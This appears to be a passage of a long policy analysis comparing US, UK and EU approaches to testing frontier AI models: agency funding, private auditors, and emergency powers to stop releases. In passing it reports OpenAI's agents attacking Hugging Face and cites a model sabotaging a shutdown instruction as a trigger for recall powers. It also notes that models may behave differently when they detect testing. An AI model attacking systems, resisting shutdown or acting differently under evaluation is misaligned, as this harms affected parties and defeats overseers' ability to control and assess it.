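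CAISI's remit is also too narrow for this work. NIST says the centre will lead "unclassified evaluations", while Trump's June order gave the classified cyber benchmarks to the NSA and other agencies. If Congress bought CAISI computers for classified work without changing this split, it might pay for two classified testing programmes.

### Access to models

CAISI still depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The three it signed in May 2026 provide for evaluation before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing them and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

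OpenAI's proposal to make testing compulsory would close the largest gap, since developers can currently refuse. But OpenAI ties the requirement to public release, so CAISI would not get access to models that a company used only internally. Private assessors would examine those models instead and pass their findings to CAISI.

The quality of an evaluator's access to a model matters as much as its right to that access. A tester who receives only the public version learns how well the safeguards work, but may not learn what the model could do if someone got round them. A law could specify that testers get a version with safeguards off, any records of the model's reasoning, and enough time and computing power to find the model's best performance. OpenAI's blueprint asks CAISI to assess both capabilities and safeguards but does not specify these terms of access.

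### A place senior enough to get help

OpenAI's plan would have the CAISI director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official, and have the White House coordinate help from other agencies. The director now reports one level lower, to the head of NIST.

Transformer's account of the Fable 5 episode suggests why rank matters. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the government forced it offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its capabilities. But the tests appear to have had little influence on the decision, which senior White House figures, Cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over. Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control chief, had pointed Congress to CAISI for such assessments. That fits this account if CAISI did the work and more powerful people gave it little weight.

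Coordination between agencies was also poor. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power networks and other essential services, had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release. A more senior CAISI director might have arranged access sooner.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some observers thought this could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. Both effects are plausible. The formal reporting line that OpenAI proposed would carry the same risk, because a Cabinet secretary can make other agencies cooperate but can also ask for a convenient result. A duty to publish therefore becomes more important as CAISI gains rank.

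Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. CAISI's tasks already conflict, since it must both test American companies' models and guard those companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The Energy Department would offer better classified facilities. But a move would disrupt a small team that has had three heads in a year, and Congress could remove the promotional tasks without moving CAISI.

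### Britain paid for testers first

The United Kingdom built a much larger evaluator without passing a frontier AI statute. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of total government spending, but this is a poor target because the cost of testing a model does not depend on the size of the country.

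UK AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered technical staff between about £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range, converted to dollars, is close to the US General Schedule maximum of $195,200. Salaries are lower in Britain, so £145,000 is more competitive in London than $195,200 is in San Francisco. Even so, the comparison suggests that stable leadership, interesting work and money for more posts can attract good researchers without matching company pay.

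UK AISI is also better connected within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously a chief AI officer at GCHQ. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The documents may understate CAISI's work, since a company can fix a problem without publishing who found it.

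However, UK AISI has no regulatory powers. If a developer stopped cooperating voluntarily, the institute would keep its staff and budget but could test only what any customer could buy or download. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill.

### Europe passed a law first

The European Union took the opposite route. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on the developer. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them work on research funding, innovation policy and other parts of the act, so the total is not comparable with UK AISI's headcount.

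Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through outside experts. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a first violation under the American state laws.

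These powers were only four months old in December 2026, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use them. The act encourages the Commission to begin with requests for information and private discussions, so the public might not see its first interventions. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
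|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | CAISI | UK AISI | AI Office |
| Frontier AI statute | No federal law | No | Yes |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Commission can demand access to models on the market |
| Power to restrict a model | None of its own | None | Yes |

Britain's experience shows that a government can build a capable evaluator before it has a statute, but not that this order is better. Britain started early and has a large AI industry in London, and companies may have given it good access partly because they hoped to avoid regulation. The EU wanted to enforce common rules across 27 countries, which it could hardly have done by voluntary agreement. With one example of each approach, nobody can separate the effect of the order from these other differences.

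Congress could fund CAISI at the British level while it continues to debate what developers must do, and the new staff could start by testing the models that companies already share. Testers take years to recruit and train, whereas a legal right of access can take effect as soon as the law does. That right would become necessary once an important developer declined to cooperate, and by then it would be too late to start hiring.

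## Who should check developers: public examiners, private auditors or both?

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for biological weapons risk by asking it 20 multiple-choice questions. If it asks them and records the answers before releasing a model, it has kept its promise, but the test is too easy to show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A competitor might promise a much better test and then skip it before a hurried release. An auditor who checked only whether companies kept their promises would pass the company with the weak test and fail its competitor.

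ARI separates two kinds of check. Examiners doing *compliance assurance* establish whether a developer follows its published framework, while those doing *adequacy assurance* establish whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. ARI would eventually let private firms do much of the compliance work, because it involves comparing a company's conduct with a fixed text. It would never delegate adequacy assurance, because judgements about what is good enough also shape the next set of standards, which only the government should write.

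The distinction is less clear than ARI suggests, because the minimum standards would also be a fixed text. ARI's argument is strongest where those standards leave room for judgement, for instance about whether a developer's tests are sufficient. Methods in frontier AI are so unsettled that most of the important cases would call for such judgement, and a private firm that decided them would in effect be making policy.

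### Audits of compliance

Large frontier developers in Illinois must have a yearly outside audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they become large frontier developers if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Incident reporting is in a different section, so a company could pass its audit even if it had failed to report an incident.

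The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (an earlier text than the final act), sets out the procedure:

1. The developer hires an auditor with experience of employing or contracting specialists in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer provides the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted copies of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read this on company premises, and may restrict note-taking.
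3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley (2026) compares this with the audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms, and suggests that AI regulation may be moving from disclosure to verification. But the Illinois auditor would not verify much about danger, because the developer with the 20 questions would pass the audit as long as it asked them.

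OpenAI wants Congress to require a similar yearly audit nationally, with common standards so that one audit could satisfy several jurisdictions. Khan objects that such an audit would test a company against its own framework and not establish whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. Illinois partly avoids the redaction problem, because its auditor sees the full documents and the audit covers the section that contains the rule limiting redactions.

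### Outside judgements of risk

The periodic technical assessments in OpenAI's plan come closer to addressing adequacy. CAISI would write the standards. For developers above a capability threshold, its certified assessors would examine security, safeguards, internal monitoring and the most capable internal models. OpenAI does not specify who would choose the assessor, who would pay or how much the public would see.

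Anthropic is more specific about what the outsider may see and publish. Each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would publish a review of the report's reasoning and redactions, and say whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Apart from confidential information, it could publish anything it liked, including complaints about how the company treated it during the review.

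An evaluator could then write that the results of the 20-question test did not support the company's conclusion. Anthropic would therefore give private evaluators much of the judgement that ARI reserves for the government, at least until a public agency could take over. ARI would object to that. The company itself would certify each year that it had followed its framework, and an Illinois auditor might reasonably object to this self-certification.

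Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient reviewer. Suppose one of three evaluators is known to be lenient. If developers choose, that firm may win most of the work, which gives the other two a reason to relax their standards. If an agency assigns evaluators at random, each can expect about a third of the work however strict it is, so leniency brings in no extra business. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning and randomly assign the highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. Its plan presents these measures as options, but firmly recommends a duty to engage an evaluator. Rating evaluators would require officials who can tell a rigorous review from a superficial one, so even a private system needs some public expertise.

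In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond periodic reviews and pledged to embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator could see a safety decision as staff made it, whereas someone reviewing a six-monthly report sees only the company's later account. Since these evaluators would be there by invitation, the company could remove one for an unwelcome finding. A statute could prevent this by fixing the length of the placement and the evaluator's rights of access and publication.

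### From public examiners to private verifiers

ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists, so it would start with government checks. One federal team would test models, and another would examine how the company works. Each would catch failures the other might miss. Testers could find that a model had crossed a danger threshold without the company reacting, and examiners could find that the company had never run a test it had promised. Reviews would be scheduled, but an incident report or a whistleblower could trigger an extra examination.

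Private verifiers would join in three phases, separately for each type of risk:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. The government and one accredited private verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine the developer.
3. Two private verifiers examine the developer, which chooses one while the government assigns the other.

A designated official, such as the Commerce Secretary, would have to certify that enough private capacity existed before a type of risk moved to the next phase. Cyber risk could therefore reach the third phase while loss of control remained in the first. The government would still conduct some examinations in every phase so that its staff kept their skills and could repeat a verifier's work.

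The third phase includes a useful check on lenient verifiers. If the verifier a developer chose kept reporting fewer problems than the assigned verifier, the regulator would investigate, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The comparison would not help if both verifiers used the same poor method, so the government has a good reason to keep examining some developers itself.

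| Design | Who checks | What they judge | Who chooses the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditor | Compliance | Developer |
| OpenAI's yearly audit | Private auditor | Compliance | Developer |
| OpenAI's technical assessment | Private assessor certified by CAISI | Capabilities, security and safeguards | Unstated |
| Anthropic | Private evaluator, perhaps later an agency | The developer's account of its risks | Developer, or random assignment |
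| ARI, compliance | Government, later private verifiers too | Compliance | Developer and government |
| ARI, adequacy | Government only | Adequacy | Government |

### California tries to create a profession

California has regulated AI assessors and auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which covers organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

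California's enacted SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups on standards. The California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary, so developers can ignore it. In Illinois, audits become compulsory on the same day as the agency's deadline. An auditor approved by California could cite that approval in Illinois as evidence of competence, although the first approvals may come too late for the first audits there.

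Legislators dropped two important ideas from earlier versions of the bill. One was a commission that would have written separate minimum and advanced standards. According to the California State Assembly, the minimum standards would have covered whether a system complied with state law, and the advanced standards whether it substantially exceeded the law's requirements and reflected best practice. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still described the commission in mid-September, after the Legislature had removed it.

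Under an earlier version, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from whoever granted it most easily. ARI's rule against such protection avoids this problem.

According to CalMatters, AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from accepting work where a financial or personal connection would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

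The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature", Citizen Portal reports. Its witness argued that nobody has objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a registry without them would create distrust. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its point about standards is sound, and Khan makes a similar one about OpenAI's plan. A state can already check an auditor's finances, but it cannot yet judge very well whether the auditor knows how to detect loss of control. Virginia has chosen to wait, and the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders a study of whether a framework for private verifiers is feasible.

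### Who pays, and who can sue

Khan points out that OpenAI's auditor would depend on the company it audits for its fee, and suggests rotation and independent selection as remedies. The Illinois rule against fees that depend on results prevents the crudest abuse, but a company could still hire a different auditor the next year.

An auditor can depend on a developer for computing power as well as money. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the evaluator METR investigated with about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not show that METR softened its findings. But a small non-profit may be unable to afford such an inquiry without the company's help, and a company might offer less help to an evaluator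 that had embarrassed it.

As a remedy, ARI proposes that developers pay into a fund, which the regulator would use to pay the verifiers. It also proposes rotating verifiers and government teams, restricting moves between examiners and developers, and capping the share of a verifier's income that may come from any one developer.

The cap on how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer is hard to apply in such a small market. If five developers paid equal fees and the cap were 25%, a verifier that specialised in biological risk and had no other income would need at least four of them as clients. In ARI's third phase each developer has two verifiers for each type of risk, so there would be ten engagements for biological risk, enough to support only two such specialists. Each developer would choose one, and the government would have to assign the other. Verifiers with other customers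 could meet the cap more easily, and ARI says it would adjust the cap to the size of the market, but a looser cap would give less protection.

Verifiers may also face lawsuits if they miss something. ARI would consider limiting their liability while the government examines the same risks, partly to encourage firms to enter the market. It would reduce that protection once the public relied mainly on private examinations. The reduction is sensible, since a firm that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful. But few small evaluators could then insure themselves against a catastrophe that caused $1 billion in damage. Full liability might leave the work to large consultancies, which often have other business with the same developers.

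### Lessons from banks, accounts and cloud services

ARI models its examiners on the Federal Reserve staff who supervise the largest banks continuously. The two industries are similar in that each has a few large firms whose risks change between annual reports and whose records are confidential. But AI examiners have no established measures for loss of control comparable to those bank examiners use, such as how much capital a bank holds against losses.

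Close supervision also does not guarantee that problems are fixed in time. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank was not among the very large banks that receive the most intensive supervision, so its failure is an imperfect test of ARI's model. But it suggests that examiners need clear deadlines for raising a problem with someone who can act on it.

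For private verifiers, ARI borrows from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. The board reviews samples of auditors' work and can penalise them, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. ARI's fund and government-assigned verifier would go further. This may be necessary because an AI verifier with four clients would depend more on each one than an accounting firm with hundreds does.

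Khan compares OpenAI's certified assessors with those in FedRAMP, the federal programme that reviews the security of cloud services. A cloud company hires an accredited assessor, which tests the service against a long list of security controls, and officials use the results to decide whether agencies may use the service. The government decided most of what counts as adequate when it wrote the list. CAISI has no such list for frontier models, so its assessors would have to make many of those judgements themselves. FedRAMP is a better precedent for checking compliance, or for narrow subjects such as the security of model weights, than for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

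### Are five developers too few for a market?

According to Khan, programmes like FedRAMP use private assessors because the government could not handle the volume. She argues that this reason is weak when there are roughly five frontier developers. Government examiners might start sooner, would not depend on the developers' fees, and would be closer to the classified information that OpenAI considers valuable. She concludes that OpenAI should justify its preference for private assessors instead of assuming it.

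Khan partly accepts the reply that the number of companies is a poor guide to the amount of work. ARI lists five types of risk, so one round for five developers would take 25 examinations, or 50 once each developer had two examiners. If every developer produced a substantially new model each quarter, there would be 100 examinations a year with a single examiner for each type of risk. ARI also expects more developers, more major modifications of existing models and more internal uses that need checking. It thinks government could keep enough expertise but probably not enough staff to do all the work.

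Khan makes the better argument about where to start, but only if Congress funds her proposal. By IFP's figures, CAISI's 2026 budget would support about 33 people, little more than one for each of those 25 examinations, leaving almost nobody for its other duties. Anthropic's plan needs far fewer people at first. If five developers each published two risk reports a year, there would be ten to review, which a handful of existing evaluators could plausibly manage.

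Private evaluators would also be useful after the government has enough staff, because a president would find them harder to silence than a public examiner. When the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, a private evaluator working under Anthropic's rules could still have published its own. But developers can influence private evaluators more easily than public ones, so Congress could give CAISI the final judgement on adequacy and still require developers to admit an outside evaluator who is free to disagree with both the company and the government.

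## Should a government be able to stop a model's release?

OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI all want outsiders to test frontier models. If a tester warns that a model is dangerous and the developer still wants to release it, OpenAI would let the developer decide, while Anthropic and ARI would give the government some means of stopping the release. The plans also differ on what should happen if officials run out of time before reaching a conclusion.

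### OpenAI: the developer decides

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would eventually evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Later versions of a model would need a new evaluation only if they crossed a set threshold, so a company could keep making small updates.

Congress would also set a deadline. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not say how long CAISI should have or when that period would begin. A developer could therefore submit a model, take two weeks to give the testers proper access, and have those weeks count toward the deadline. Congress could prevent this by starting the period only when the testers have everything they need.

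Khan says this arrangement is not really a gate and compares it to "a well-funded government red team", a team that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. She accepts that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public, but it also removes the only step that could block a release.

OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated systems in federal agencies would give developers some reason to wait for CAISI's evaluation. A company that released a model after a missed deadline might be unable to sell it to the government until CAISI had evaluated it. The ban would matter little to a company with few government customers.

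### Anthropic: a list of violations

Anthropic offers legislators a set of measures to combine as they like. A government agency would review developers' published documents and the reports of independent evaluators, looking for four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published a required risk report, evaluation or system card (the document that describes a new model's tests and risks).
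2. The evaluator had a conflict of interest or was not qualified.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might act before suing, but its measures would end after a set period unless a court upheld them.

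Congress could also stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but the outcome would then depend on the choice of evaluator. If CAISI's tests suggested that a model was dangerous and the company's evaluator disagreed, the agency could stop the release only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified, conflicted or rushed. The fourth violation also gives a company a reason to describe its risks mildly, since the government could use an honest admission as evidence.

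The plan would deter dangerous releases more than it would block them. Developers would publish a risk report every six months and a system card when they released a model, so the agency would often be reviewing a model that customers were already using.

### ARI: an emergency order

Under ARI's plan, a few senior officials named in the statute could order a developer to stop building a model, using it internally or releasing it. They could also require specific safeguards or recall a model from the market. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

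If the government went to court, the order would stay in force until the judge ruled or a fixed period ran out. ARI does not say how long that period should be. The 72-hour limit therefore covers only the time officials have to go to court, and a developer might have to wait much longer for a decision.

The court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. In US administrative law, this phrase usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judge would have reached a different one. If Congress used it in that sense, the government would win many close cases.

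ARI expects emergency orders to be rare because developers would have to state in their safety frameworks when they would stop. But it also suggests that developers halt further development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, and its plan gives the government the final say on adequacy. An examiner could therefore delay a release by disputing a safeguard, and the 72-hour limit would not apply. Congress would need to add a deadline and a right of appeal here too, or officials could easily get around the limits on emergency orders.

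### Two bills with emergency powers

Members of the House introduced two bills that would grant similar powers on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

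The other bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. Officials could not use it to stop a release before an incident. But the bill would also require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their models, without which the recall powers in the other plans might not work.

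| Plan | Grounds for acting | Length of an order | Who has to go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | No orders | Nobody |
| Anthropic | One of four violations | Until the developer corrects the violation | Agency, in the stricter version |
| ARI | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court | Government |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Developer |
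| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has happened | No fixed limit | Developer |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. The blog commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* puts an AI product cycle at less than 90 days. If that is right, an order could last longer than the model's commercial life.

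ARI's rule is fairer because it makes the government start the court case. The FRONTIER Act's advantage is that each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic received no such explanation when it had to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Congress could include both requirements in one law.

### When testers fall behind

An invented example shows how OpenAI's deadline might work. Five developers each submit four models a year, and a CAISI team needs six weeks to evaluate one. Each team can complete between eight and nine evaluations a year, so two teams can evaluate about 17 of the 20 models. About three models a year would reach the public untested.

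Three teams could complete 26 evaluations a year but still fall behind if all five developers submitted a model in the same week, which might happen because they compete to answer each other's launches. If the deadline were eight weeks, the teams would finish the first three models after six weeks and the other two after twelve. Those two could go on sale after week eight, four weeks before their evaluations were finished.

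Khan objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". The rule could also reward a developer for submitting a model when CAISI is busy. She suggests that a missed deadline could trigger a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, a four-week extension would give CAISI just enough time to test all five models.

An extension would not solve a lasting shortage of staff. With two teams and 20 models arriving evenly through the year, the wait for a team would grow by about eight weeks a year, so a four-week extension would postpone untested releases by only about six months.

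OpenAI's rule gives the government a reason to avoid delay. If every missed deadline led to an extension, Congress could underfund CAISI and developers would have to wait longer to release their models. A reasonable compromise would be to allow one extension per model, require CAISI to publish its reasons, and let the developer supply vetted customers in the meantime. CAISI could also test the models that seem most dangerous first, so that any it didn't test in time would probably be less dangerous.

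### The comparison with aircraft

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI regulation should resemble that of agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Frontier models would be tested, as aircraft are, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards.

The FAA controls an airliner at several stages. The manufacturer must first show, through analysis and ground and flight tests, that its design meets published standards. The FAA then approves the manufacturer's production system, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. If a fault emerges later, the agency can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and lifted the order in November 2020.

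Several of these practices would suit AI. A regulator could examine the company as well as the product, and could withdraw a model after release if a serious fault appeared. It could also delegate some of the work, as the FAA does when it authorises a manufacturer's employees to carry out much of the certification under its supervision. The 737 MAX shows the risk of delegation. FAA officials did not fully understand how powerful Boeing had made a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from one sensor. The agency could have refused certification, but it lacked the information that would have led it to do so.

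The comparison with aviation is weaker for safety tests. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and an engineer can measure whether it does. Nobody has a comparable figure for loss of control over an AI model. Investigators have also studied air crashes for about a century, so designers know to prepare for metal fatigue, ice and engine failure. AI developers are still discovering how their models fail, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

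The FAA can spend years certifying an airliner because the manufacturer may sell it for decades. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so a government that took years to approve one would in effect ban it.

Amodei recognises part of this problem. He says Anthropic has found with its own voluntary policies that fixed requirements can take up most of the compliance work yet matter little, while omitting some of the biggest risks. A statute would be much harder to correct than a company's own policy.

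Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model unless the agency had found a violation, whereas an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA approves it. The agency's power would therefore be closer to the FAA's power to ground aircraft than to its power to certify them. Amodei thinks governments may need stricter measures later, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

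### The case against a veto

A government that can stop a release can use that power against its opponents. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives two hypothetical examples. An administration could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Or it could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor. The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of Trump, but a president of either party could do these things.

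The centre still wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models. Under its proposal, the government would have to disclose its actions, courts could review them, and Congress might be able to overrule the president. Court review would protect a company that knew it had been blocked, but it would do less to prevent secret favours. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards. Unless the agency published its decisions, this rule would be hard to enforce, because a company could not compare its treatment with a competitor's.

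Delay is another drawback. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, argues in *What Should Be Done* that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting reduces that income. He adds that companies improve their safeguards by seeing how large numbers of people use a model, and that limiting access to a few approved customers would concentrate power among those who already have it. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, though he says the views are his own.

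Delaying a model's release would do less commercial harm if every American developer faced the same wait, since none would fall behind the others. But foreign developers could keep selling, and American cyber defenders would have to wait for better tools.

A veto could also protect established companies. A large developer could survive a 90-day suspension, while a start-up with one model might run out of money. Khan's "tollbooth" objection applies with more force if the government can block a release as well as add to its cost. If every company needed approval, a newcomer would pay for the process each time it released a model, but a power reserved for emergencies would cost it little unless officials used it. The FRONTIER Act also reserves its most demanding duty, continuous assessment by a licensed private organisation, for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10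 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

### When does testing become licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to act and must wait if it gets no answer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested licensing the deployment of frontier models, and possibly their development, as one way to enforce safety standards. It also warned against overregulating and moving too slowly. Trump's June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing, but Ball thinks it could lead there anyway. The Lexington Institute's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order* quotes him as saying the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

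Ball is particularly worried about classified tests. If a company does not know the standard, it has to ask officials whether a release is acceptable. Officials may be blamed for a disaster but are unlikely to be blamed for a delay, so they have good reason to refuse or ask for more time. The voluntary test then works like a permit, though Congress never required one. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order's review periods and special tier of trusted partners could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet.

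Events have supported Ball's argument only in part. In June he predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had some safety standard. The government instead allowed Fable 5 back on the market and GPT-5.6 to launch before it had finished its framework. But OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Ball prefers CAISI to the NSA because it is a civilian agency and could do most of its testing in the open. Zvi quotes him in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* as saying that this is how to keep testing from becoming licensing. With a published test, a developer could check its own model in advance and show a court or the press that a refusal was unreasonable. This would be harder with tests on biological and nuclear weapons, where some questions have to stay secret.

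Open testing would not remove the pressure on companies either. Zvi, who writes about AI policy, expects that if CAISI's results came back "flashing red", the government would step in whether or not it had specific authority, and the major developers would take the hint. If he is right, OpenAI's plan would still leave the government with a veto in practice, but without rules on when to use it or how companies could appeal.

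Ball would regulate the developer instead of each model, using private auditors certified by the government. He argues that companies release new versions constantly, and that future models may change every day or differ for each user. Regulating developers would avoid a queue before every launch. However, he also suggests that the government could require the largest developers to obtain certification to take part in the AI field, which would be a licence for the company even if private auditors made the decisions.

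Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* argues, by contrast, that the order's main flaw is that review before release is not mandatory. It favors basing a legal threshold on a model's hacking ability rather than its ability to help with biological weapons, because hacking ability is easier to test and less disputed. The two positions are closer than they seem, since a mandatory test with a published standard would answer Ball's complaint that nobody knows the rules.

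A narrow legal power could restrain the government more than having no law. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But this might not have prevented the suspension of Fable 5, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on export controls. A future secretary could do the same and say the aim was to keep technology from foreign armies. The Center for American Progress's rule is better for this case because it would require disclosure and court review whichever legal authority officials used.

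### The limits of publicity and lawsuits

OpenAI's plan relies on public disclosure and the threat of lawsuits instead of a government veto. Khan thinks this can work for most of the plan but not for the worst cases, because neither disclosure nor lawsuits can undo a catastrophe.

Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In another invented example, a company expects to earn $5 billion from a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the profit, so society would be better off without the release. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and the release still looks profitable.

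This is a good argument for a power to stop releases, but only where testers can recognise the danger in advance. They can measure hacking ability fairly well, so officials could give a judge real evidence. With loss of control, an official would often have to choose between stopping a model on suspicion and letting it through without knowing whether it was safe.

The case for acting before release also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model afterward. If a model runs on the company's own computers, officials can sometimes wait for better evidence and recall it later. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at short notice in June. Waiting is still risky, because an attacker might need only a few hours.

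If Congress wanted to require approval for only one kind of release, open-weight models would be the most sensible choice, because nobody can recall them. For the same reason, when CAISI misses its deadline, extending the deadline would be better than automatically permitting the release. The requirement would burden American developers of open models and the researchers who use them, while a Chinese company could still publish a similar model without US approval.

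## Should a federal law replace state laws, and could Congress pass one?

A federal power to stop releases would need an act of Congress, and negotiations over any such act keep returning to whether it should replace state laws. AI companies want a single set of national rules. Safety groups and many Democrats would let Congress replace state laws only in exchange for a strong federal law. State laws are their main source of leverage, because a company that no longer has to deal with rules in California, New York and Illinois has much less reason to support federal regulation.

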